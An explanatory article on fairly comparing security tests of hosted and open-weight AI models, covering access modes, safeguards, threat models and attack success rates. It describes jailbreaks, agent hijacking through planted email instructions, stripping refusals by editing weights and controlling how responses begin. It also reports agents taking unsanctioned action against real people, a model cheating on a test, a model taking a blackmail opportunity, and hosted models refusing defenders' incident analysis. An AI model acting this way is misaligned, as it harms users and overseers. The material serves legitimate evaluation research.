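# Comparing the security of hosted and open-weight AI models fairly: access, threat models and baselines

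## What is being compared: hosted models, open-weight models and three kinds of security test

A security comparison of AI models ranks them by the harm that could come through them. Some comparisons measure how much a model could help an attacker, some how easily a user can get round its refusals, and some how easily an outsider can turn it against the person using it. Government institutes, AI developers and security firms publish these rankings, mostly for large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) and for agents, which are language models that can read files, browse the web and run commands with little supervision. Hosted models run only on servers that the developer or a partner controls, while anyone can download and alter open-weight models. Testers therefore work under different conditions for the two groups, and a gap in scores may come from those conditions.

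The main public evaluator in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on Chinese open models, calls it the government's primary entity for AI testing and cites its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which critics have disputed. The centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by late October 2026, when FedScoop published *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but its earlier evaluations carry the older name. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tracked the cyber abilities of the most advanced models since 2023.

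Private companies also test models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the security company Irregular's trial of GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Developers also test their rivals' models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined the same model for Anthropic, which sells competing models.

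### Weights, and three ways to reach a model

A model's weights are the numbers, or parameters, that are learned in training and determine its output for a given input. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who is running it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes the usual distinction between closed-weight and open-weight models. The parameters of a closed-weight, or hosted, model are private, and users can reach it only through interfaces the developer controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them and modify them. An open-weight model is less open than an "open source" one, since the developer normally keeps the training data private. Meinhardt and colleagues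 describe openness as a gradient, with licences of varying strictness.

The label describes the model, but testers can reach the same model by different routes. TechInformed lists several for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Testers can download the weights or buy access through Moonshot's own API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another). Other companies may also offer the model as a service, though the larger ones need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the firms that host other developers' models. The route a tester takes is called the access mode, and it determines much of what the tester can find out.

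| Access mode | What the tester can see | What the tester can change | Who holds the server's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Answers, plus whatever else the developer chooses to return | Prompts, tools and the settings on offer | The developer |
| Third-party host | Answers, plus whatever else the host returns; the published weights, but not proof that the host runs them unaltered | Prompts, tools and the settings on offer | The host |
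| Self-hosted copy | Everything, including the model's internal calculations | Everything, including the weights | The tester |

A tester who gets a refusal through a developer's API often cannot tell whether it came from the model or from a filter on the server. The developer can also update the model during a test. A third-party host may have added its own filters or compressed the weights to save money, and compression can change the answers. Only a self-hosted copy stays exactly as it was when downloaded, but running it requires hardware that many testers do not have.

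Limited access can restrict even government tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Because of the hosting arrangements, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests. One overall score for Kimi K3 is therefore based on a single set of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the scores of the models it is compared with.

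Buyers face much the same questions as testers. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, the security researcher Assaf Morag advises companies to find out where the model runs, what data leaves their premises, who operates the servers, how updates arrive and whether anyone independent can audit the model. Companies cannot answer these questions from the model's country of origin.

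### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers protect models at two levels. Model-level safeguards are behaviours trained into the model, chiefly refusing certain requests. System-level safeguards are applied on the server, outside the model. They include classifiers (programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and bans on offending accounts.

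Refusal training changes a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets the refusal training. A classifier is a separate program and an account ban is a record in a company's database, so neither is included in the download. According to AISI, monitoring, classifiers and bans work only while someone controls access to the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add a classifier for its own customers, but nobody can make everyone who has the weights do the same. The developer also cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded, or fix weaknesses in them.

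Safeguards trained into the weights may not last, either. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. In its own tests, recent open-weight models showed little refusal behaviour to reverse. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but complied after a few repeat attempts.

### What the three kinds of test measure

A capability test measures the most a model can do. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models.

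A score of 28.5 is a reason for a company to use the model to find holes in its own network, but also a reason for an official to worry about criminals using it. A single developer can treat the score as both a selling point and a risk. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3's cybersecurity gains when it unveiled the model in August 2026. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the company also held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation and hardening.

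A safeguard test measures whether a model or product refuses or blocks harmful requests. A tester might send a hundred requests for help breaking into a stranger's email account, some worded plainly and some written as jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. More refusals mean a better score on this test, but a model that refused everything would score perfectly and be useless. ITPro quotes the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warning that the guardrails that stop attackers can also stop a victim from using the same model to investigate an attack in progress.

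The same set of questions can test both capability and safeguards. Scale AI and CAISSI built DualChem, the chemistry test that FedScoop describes, from 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, which is a capability result. They also answered most of the questions they had identified as dual-use, which is a safeguard result. A model that became more capable without better safeguards would be more worrying than before.

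The remaining test measures agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in data that an agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message might tell it to forward the user's files to an outside address. If the agent forwards the files, the attacker has hijacked it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of this kind using AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious one hidden in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. A low attack success rate can mean that the agent has good defences or that it isn't capable enough to carry out a complicated malicious task.

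### Attackers, yardsticks and rates

The user is the attacker in a safeguard test and the victim in a hijacking test, where the attacker is somebody else who may never have had an account with the developer. In a capability test, the worry is what a person could do with the model, and nobody is attacking it. Security researchers keep these situations apart by writing down a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, knowledge and budget they have. For example, a petty criminal with an ordinary chatbot account has to get past every system-level safeguard the company runs, while an intelligence service running a downloaded model on its own servers faces none of them.

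Capability tests also have a threat model, even when the evaluator doesn't state it. In "The Last Ones", the attacker already has a foothold in the network, no defenders respond, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, but because of these conditions, UK AISI and CAISI limit their conclusion about the model to small and weakly defended networks.

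A score of 17 steps out of 32 means little without knowing how far other models got, so evaluators also run a reference model, or baseline, alongside the one they are studying. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, and separately rated its safeguards and security as "mixed". Evaluators use such matches to calculate a capability lag, the time between the release dates of two models that perform equally well. AISI put this lag at 4 to 7 months for cyber skills in mid-2026.

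For jailbreaks and hijacking the usual figure is the attack success rate (ASR). In its simplest form it is a fraction:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ attacks attempted

If 12 of 60 attempts work, the attack success rate (ASR) is 20%, but the rate depends on how attempts are counted. CAISI tried five planted tasks on an agent running a Claude model from October 2024, long since superseded, and got an average ASR of 57%. When it tried each attack 25 times on the same agent and counted the repeated attempts, the average rose to 80%. The average also gives equal weight to all five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom.

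### Same refusal training, different scores

A hypothetical example shows how access and safeguards affect test results. Two companies release models, Alder and Birch, with identical refusal training. A tester sends each model the same 100 jailbreaks. In both models, the training stops 60 of them and fails to stop the other 40.

Birch is an open-weight model that the tester runs on an office machine. The tester sees all 40 harmful answers, so the ASR is 40%. Alder is a hosted model with a classifier on the server, which catches 30 of the 40 harmful answers before they reach the tester, so its ASR is 10%. As products, Birch is four times as easy to jailbreak as Alder in this test, but the two models behaved identically. The difference comes from Alder's classifier.

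Suppose the tester then runs a capability test on the same two models. Each can solve 50 of 100 hacking exercises, but Alder's classifier misclassifies 30 of Alder's solutions as real attacks and blocks them, so Birch scores 50 and Alder scores 20. The classifier made Alder look safer in the first test and less capable in the second, and a reader of both results might conclude that the hosted model is safe because it is weak.

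If Alder's developer agrees, the tester could switch the classifier off. Both models would then have jailbreak scores of 40%, which would be a fair comparison of their training but a poor guide to what a criminal with an ordinary Alder account could get. The tester could instead leave Alder's classifier on and put a copy in front of Birch, which would bring both scores to 10%. That result would help a company planning to offer Birch to its customers, but it wouldn't apply to an attacker who downloads Birch and runs it without the classifier.

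In their assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards disabled, to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. They noted that the public versions have those safeguards on. Disabling them is right for measuring capability. But the assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits, and the runs don't show whether the American products' safeguards would have done so, because the system-level ones were off.

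### What depends on the results

Procurement rules are one thing at stake in these comparisons. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a joint investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the investigation's 12 recommendations include barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and evaluating them systematically. A federal order already keeps DeepSeek off civilian agencies' systems. The coding platform Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

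Test results also affect developers' release decisions, as with Z.ai's two-week delay. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected defenders because the model could build working exploits.

Both kinds of decision contribute to the wider dispute over Chinese open-weight models, where people cite different tests to support similar conclusions. In their foreword to the report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the chairmen rely on evidence of capability. They cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 builds exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, and NIST's ranking of the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The Manhattan Institute, which argues for more American open-weight releases, relies instead on findings that Chinese models are far easier to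 jailbreak and hijack.

These results matter more for some uses than for others. How well a model can attack a corporate network matters a great deal to a government deciding how to prepare for criminals who download it. Airbnb, one of the companies the committees examined, uses models from the Chinese company Alibaba in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A company in that position should worry more about whether a stranger's message could hijack its support agent, which exploit-building scores don't measure.

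## Fixing the question first, then setting access and safeguards to match

A government preparing for criminals who use downloaded models and a company worried about its support agent need tests with different access and safeguards. An evaluator who picks these settings first, perhaps because they are the easiest to get, may end up answering the wrong question.

The nonprofit SaferAI ran into this problem when it gave offensive cyber tasks to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The result is clear evidence of how readily each model helps with an attack, but it can't be used to compare their abilities because Claude has no complete benchmark result. If SaferAI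 had scored Claude's refusals as failures, one of the more capable models on the market would have ranked near the bottom.

### Four questions and the set-up for each

Most readers of a security comparison want the answer to one of four questions. Each question implies an attacker, and the attacker's position determines which access and safeguards the tester should use.

| Question | Attacker | Access | Safeguards | Claim the result can support |
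|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the most the model can do? | A skilled user whom no filter stops | Hosted: a special arrangement with the developer. Open-weight: a self-hosted copy | System-level safeguards off for every model | Model A can do more than model B |
| What can a member of the public get from the product? | Someone with an ordinary account | The public app or API, including the one that an open-weight developer runs | Everything on, as sold | On this date, product A gave harmful help more often than product B |
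| How exposed is a company that builds an agent on it? | An outsider who can plant text where the agent will read it | The route the company would use | The company's planned set-up, with any filter it would add | Outsiders hijack an agent built this way on A more often than one built on B |
| What does a release add for attackers? | Anyone able to download and run the weights | A self-hosted copy, set against the tools attackers already have | None added to the copy; hosted products keep theirs | With these weights, attackers can do things they could not do before |

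A tester needs the developer's help to measure the most a hosted model can do, because classifiers on the server may otherwise block the more dangerous attempts. For this reason, AISI tests with providers' cyber classifiers disabled. It says this is common in frontier testing and that the public cannot get the models in that form. A tester without such an arrangement can still publish a score for a hosted model, but only as a lower limit on its ability. Even AISI's arrangement may understate what a model can do, because refusal training remains in both hosted and open-weight models unless someone alters the weights.

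Switching safeguards off also makes the tester responsible for containing the model. AISI described its settings in a report on an incident during a routine cyber evaluation. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and its agents took what AISI called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

A test of the product as offered needs the opposite settings, with every filter on and no special permissions. Its results can differ sharply from a ranking by ability. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face found this in July 2026, after an autonomous agent broke into parts of its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with leading hosted models, but they refused requests containing real attack commands and other traces of the intrusion. It finished the work on a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2. That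 model scores well below the best American models on CAISI's cyber benchmarks, so Hugging Face would have chosen the wrong tool for the job if it had relied on a capability ranking. This is a single case, and the company did not name the providers whose models refused, but a product test should include cases like it.

A company that builds an agent has to worry about an outsider who never touches the model directly, so a fair test uses a copy of whatever the company will run. When the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of agent risks in December 2026, co-founder Zico Kolter said that a company hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know that reasonable alignment comes built in. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in the tracker's hijacking tests, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks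 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Those rates are a reasonable guide for a company that will run either model without adding safeguards. A company that plans to screen incoming email before the agent reads it should test with the screen in place, and it may find a much smaller gap.

A release's marginal risk is the difference between what attackers can do with the new weights and what they could already do without them. That baseline should include hosted models with their safeguards on, since that is how most attackers encounter them. Marginal risk depends heavily on the choice of reference models, and few developers measure it well. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed-weight deployment and miss risks specific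 to open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the approaches they propose, and most met none.

### Two set-ups in one report: CAISI on GLM-5.2

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, dated 8 July 2026, CAISI changes the set-up when the question changes. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs, but downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's API or any third-party host, and it warns that tests run through those services may give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

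For the capability tests, CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to reduce refusals. Model-level safeguards stayed on in every model, including GLM-5.2. In one of the tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, models build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running code of its own choosing. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

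For the safeguard and hijacking tests, CAISI switched the American models back to their public configuration, including any classifiers for particular subjects. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese open-weight models with no added filter, because that is how they would run if self-hosted. It left Mythos Preview out of these tests, presumably because there was no public version to test.

The safeguard results depend a good deal on how requests are worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 cyber requests that CAISI wrote with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. It complied with sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in greater detail than the American ones.

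CAISI then gave the deployed versions 10 ExploitBench tasks, which ask for exploits without malicious framing. It let each model work for up to 300 messages and recorded the average number completed before the model refused or the product blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyber offence when a request lacks an overtly malicious purpose.

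For agents, the number of messages before a cutoff is a better measure than the refusal rate. A product that cuts a model off at message 5 gives an attacker far less help than one that cuts it off at message 250, but a refusal rate counts each as one refusal. However, the message count does not show how much of the exploit existed when the work stopped, and it does not distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by a classifier. The sample is also small, with ten tasks that all involve flaws in one piece of software.

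CAISI's results support the claim that, at least for biology questions, someone running GLM-5.2 on their own machines meets fewer obstacles than a customer of the American products. They don't show that Z.ai trains its models to refuse less than Anthropic does, because the American scores also reflect the effect of classifiers. Nor do they show that Z.ai's own service is easier to misuse than Anthropic's, since CAISI never tested that service. According to the summary, GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer biology questions than those of "reference U.S. models", and a reader who stops there could easily mistake this for either of the unsupported claims.

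### What the Kimi K3 assessment compared

UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3, published two weeks later, reuses only the capability set-up. The average ExploitBench score for the leading American models comes from the assessment's charts, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
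| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the simulated network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Full code execution, the most serious outcome on the scale, means that the exploit lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the leading American models did on about half the tasks. The gap in ability is large and appears on both tests. Knowing this helps a government estimate how long it has before such skills reach models that nobody can withdraw.

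It is much less useful for judging what a criminal could do that week. The American models ran without the system-level safeguards that ordinary account holders would have faced, and UK AISI and CAISI did not measure how much of the 76% would remain with those safeguards in place. SaferAI's unfinished benchmark suggests that, for at least one American product, very little might remain. So K3 could be the weaker model and still help an attacker more.

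The Decoder also linked the gap to K3's training data. American officials had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive cyber requests. Answers collected that way would contain few examples of exploit-building, which could explain why K3 does well on general benchmarks and badly on this one. This is possible, but the test can't distinguish it from simpler explanations, such as Moonshot having spent less effort on exploit development.

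Readers also can't safely compare scores across the two assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24.4% in the joint assessment. The best American score in the July report was 57.2%, well below the 76.2% average in the joint assessment, whose text does not name the models behind that average. Newer American models probably account for most of the jump, since GLM-5.2's score changed so little, but a change in the set-up could also have contributed.

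#### How did the institutes reach K3?

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights were public, and they don't say who was hosting it. They could have used Moonshot's API, another company's service or an early copy of the weights. In its July study of the capability lag, AISI said it would test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public. That makes an early copy less likely but doesn't rule it out.

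The route matters because Moonshot's service includes a filter. For *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) sent the same harmless test prompts to K3 through Moonshot's service and through a copy of the weights hosted by the American company Together. K3 refused 70% of them on Moonshot's service and 4% on Together's. Agarwal attributes the difference to the filter, which returned empty answers to most of the prompts. If the institutes used Moonshot's service, a similar filter could have cut some attempts short and lowered K3's scores. The institutes report no such interference with exploit development, so the effect was probably small, but readers can't check this.

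The weights have been available since 27 July, and a self-hosted test would settle the matter. UK AISI and CAISI updated their page on 12 August, but it still describes a selective set of tests. As of 25 November, AISI's blog listed no later assessment of K3.

#### A safeguard finding with nothing beside it

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, but the joint assessment, unlike CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, includes no test of the American products in their public form for comparison. It also gives no refusal rate, and because it doesn't specify how K3 was accessed, it is unclear whether "safeguards" means only K3's refusal training or also Moonshot's filter.

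The capability scores also allow a comparison of refusal training, which the assessment leaves out. With their classifiers off, the leading American models achieved full code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. If their refusal training was still active, as it was in the GLM-5.2 tests, it didn't stop them from building exploits any more than K3's stopped K3. The models may therefore differ little in how readily they refuse this kind of task, and any advantage of the American products would come from the classifiers that the institutes switched off.

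UK AISI and CAISI could have provided the missing comparison with little extra work. CAISI already had a 10-task test of deployed American products. Running K3 on the same tasks, once through Moonshot's service and once from the weights, would have given them results to compare with the safeguard finding.

### Identical treatment or realistic use

These choices reflect a disagreement among evaluators about what makes a comparison fair. Some think every model should be tested under the same conditions, while others think each model should be tested as people will use it. The two approaches can rank the same models in opposite orders.

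Identical treatment follows the ordinary logic of an experiment. If two things differ between the groups, the experimenter can't tell which one caused the result. A safeguard test that compares a filtered hosted product with an unfiltered open-weight model has exactly this flaw, and a little arithmetic makes it visible. Let "open" be the attack success rate on a self-hosted copy with no filter, "product" the rate on a hosted model as sold, and "unfiltered" the rate on that same hosted model with its system-level safeguards off. Then:

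open − product = (open − unfiltered) + (unfiltered − product)

The difference between the open-weight model and the hosted model without its filter comes from the models themselves, mainly their refusal training. The filter accounts for the rest of the gap between the open-weight model and the hosted product. For Alder and Birch, the invented models with identical training, the whole 30-point gap came from the filter. In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI measured the open-weight model and the American products but published no figure for the American models without their filters, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the filters and how much from the models.

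In a similar comparison, *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) traced which layer stopped each attack. The researchers built small teams of AI agents on five models and hid malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Teams running on OpenAI's GPT-5, behind Microsoft Azure's content filter, resisted all 90 attacks hidden in tool results and stored notes, but the filter stopped 54 of them. Two Claude models with no provider filter also resisted all 90, as did a small self-hosted copy of the open-weight model Llama. Another small open-weight model, Qwen, resisted 84.

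Hossain and colleagues conclude that it is better to group their results by whether a provider's filter is present than by whether the model is open. An evaluator who looked only at the success rates would have credited GPT-5 with 54 refusals it never made. The evidence for the general conclusion is weaker. They never ran GPT-5 without Azure's filter, so they can't say how it would have done alone, and they ran only 30 trials of each type of attack per model.

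Supporters of identical treatment can also cite working examples. The research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and ranked them by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Developers can see from such a ranking whose protection needs the most work, and none can complain that a rival had an easier test.

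The argument for testing models under realistic conditions is that criminals use the tools they can get. An ordinary criminal cannot buy a hosted model with its classifiers off, and one who downloads an open-weight model has no reason to add a filter. A test that gives both models the same safeguards therefore measures at least one of them in a setup that doesn't exist outside the laboratory. Developers also get no credit for paying for classifiers, monitoring and staff to investigate abuse, although these may be the protections that matter most in practice.

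Open-weight models also lose some protection over time. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and argues that the loss of system-level safeguards calls for a different margin of safety. On this view, testing such a model behind a filter would hide the loss of system-level safeguards that makes its release different.

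On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published a safety index based on realistic use. Its tests, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), imitate how a motivated actor could approach each model. Hosted models run through their developers' own services, while open-weight models run locally without safety classifiers. The index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives refusals more weight.

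Each approach has a weakness that its supporters tend to overlook. A "realistic" comparison must specify which user it represents. The motivated actor in the index would skip the filters on an open-weight model, but many people use GLM-5.2 or K3 through a company's app or API, with whatever protection that company has added, and the index does not describe what they get. An "identical" comparison can mean turning every filter off or applying the same filter to every model, and an outsider can rarely confirm that a hosted model has no filter left. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting access conditions separately from measured behaviour, and acknowledging that testers can observe less of a closed model than of an open one.

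Much of the dispute goes away once the evaluator has fixed the question. Models should be tested under identical conditions to compare their capabilities or how well their developers trained them to refuse, and under realistic conditions to find out what people can do with them. That leaves headline rankings that label one model "less safe" without specifying for whom. If officials will use such a ranking to make decisions about misuse, it should be based on realistic conditions, since they are trying to prevent harm rather than grade training. But the evaluator should also publish the hosted model's score without filters wherever the developer allows that test, because otherwise readers will keep attributing the effect of a missing filter to the open model's weights.

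In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), FAR.AI similarly argued that companies should report dangerous-capability results both before and after applying safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1, but Anthropic had published results only for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place. These models are now old, but the example shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. Anyone who compared Anthropic's figures with Google's would have been comparing a model with its refusals turned down to one with its safeguards on.

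Some benchmarks already include terms for this distinction. The OECD catalogue entry *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, which describes a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, separates "bare models", which have no external guardrails, from "AI systems", which may include filters. Evaluators could easily publish that label next to every score.

### Adding a free filter to the open weights

Besides testing the hosted product and the bare open weights, an evaluator could test the same weights behind a filter that anyone can download. This treats the open-weight model more equally and is still realistic, because a company could run that combination. Meta's Llama Guard is one suitable filter. The Next Web reports that the French developer Mistral has released another, Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

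Hossain and colleagues come closest to running this design. Besides the hidden instructions, they tested malicious instructions placed directly in the user's request, with and without their own filter, which compares incoming text with a list of 20 known attack phrases. They also tested reworded versions of the same instructions. They counted an attack as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer.

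| Model | Direct attack, no added filter | Direct attack, added filter | Reworded attack, no added filter | Reworded attack, added filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 behind Azure's filter | 33% | 17% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen, self-hosted | 80% | 3% | 63% | 60% |
| Llama, self-hosted | 77% | 10% | 57% | 57% |

Without the added filter, GPT-5 looks more than twice as safe as the open-weight models against direct attacks. With it, Qwen and Llama do better than GPT-5 does behind Azure's filter alone. Against the reworded attacks, both the added filter and the choice of model made almost no difference. An evaluator who tests the third arm using only attacks that the filter already recognises will make the open-weight model look safer than it is, and might conclude that a free filter closes the gap entirely.

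A badly designed third arm can also credit the filter with refusals that came from the model. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put the same freely available filter in front of two open-weight models and measured the filter's share of the refusals. The filter produced 41% to 45% of them when it read the attackers' text as sent, and the models produced the rest. The filter's share was zero when the harmful content arrived by a route it didn't check, and 99% when the researchers let it read the plain request behind a disguised attack.

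That last figure could never occur in real use, where a filter receives only what the attacker sends. But Zhang and colleagues found published test software that gives filters this advantage by default. Their remedy takes no extra work. Because the filter replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, an evaluator can count the filter's blocks separately from the model's own refusals, even in results collected earlier.

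The evaluator also has to change one thing at a time. Agarwal's audit of K3 compared Moonshot's filtered service with Together's unfiltered copy, and some results differed several-fold. In a scenario that gave K3 an opportunity for blackmail, it took it in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on Together's, depending on how Agarwal scored the answers. But K3's step-by-step reasoning was on at Moonshot and off at Together, so the filter, the reasoning or both could have caused the difference. Agarwal acknowledges this and treats the two figures as a range.

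None of these studies compares a leading open-weight model behind a free filter with current American products on the same harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues used open-weight models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while K3 has 2.8 trillion. So there is no good evidence yet on how much a free filter would narrow the gap that CAISI found for GLM-5.2. It might close more of the gap in biology, where GLM-5.2 answers sensitive questions that a filter could recognise from their subject. In cyber, GLM-5.2 already refuses most plainly malicious requests but accepts requests for exploits with no stated bad purpose. A general-purpose filter might let those through too, or it might block defenders who send the same requests.

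## Counting attacks that are possible only with the weights

Attackers with their own copy of an open-weight model can run it without any filter. They can also carry out several attacks that customers of a hosted service cannot, and evaluators disagree about whether a safeguard test should count these attacks. Excluding them makes open-weight models look safer than they are in an attacker's hands, but including them can mean that the test compares levels of access rather than the models themselves.

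### What a copy of the weights adds

Most importantly, having the weights lets an attacker change the model. The attacker can edit the weights to weaken or remove refusals and, with more money, train the model further in the skills an attack requires. Some hosted services sell fine-tuning, but the provider then sees the training data and can screen it.

Whoever runs the model also controls how each response begins, and the beginning affects what follows. This control depends on the interface, not the weights. A hosted service could offer it too, and a company hosting an open-weight model could withhold it, so evaluators have to check what each service allowed on the day of the test.

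A private copy also runs without monitoring or account bans. Most safeguard tests barely measure this difference. A tester who sends 100 prompts in an afternoon, perhaps from an account exempt from bans, would miss a ban that an ordinary customer would have received the next morning.

Attackers with their own copy of the weights can also keep trying as long as they can pay for the computing. If an attack works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A provider that closes the account after five attempts reduces that chance to about 10%.

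### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

On 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues reported that attackers could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against "safeguarded Claude models". Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result. The figures are also hard to interpret because they cover three kinds of access, two of which Claude's customers don't have.

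Vonk (2026), who usually argues for running models locally, gives the fullest breakdown in the blog post *Open weights, no brakes*. Anthropic's researchers put GLM-5.3 in a simulated environment, made 50 attempts with each method and counted how often the model complied with a harmful request. GLM-5.3 refused when they asked outright.

| What the attacker controls | GLM-5.3 went along | Same attack on Claude | Does Claude's API allow it? | What the contrast compares |
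|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, which misdescribes the task | 64% | Tried, no successes | Yes | An unfiltered model with a safeguarded product |
| How the response begins | 92% | No attempt reported | No | Access modes |
| The weights | 100% | No attempt reported | No | Access modes |

Only the misleading prompt produced results for both models. Readers could easily miss this because the summary by Fasano and colleagues groups the three methods together. *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, an article in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, likewise reports that safeguarded Claude did not do the harmful work under the same conditions. The other two methods had no successes against Claude because its customers can't attempt them. Anthropic has Claude's weights, so it could compare the models themselves by running both attacks on an internal copy.

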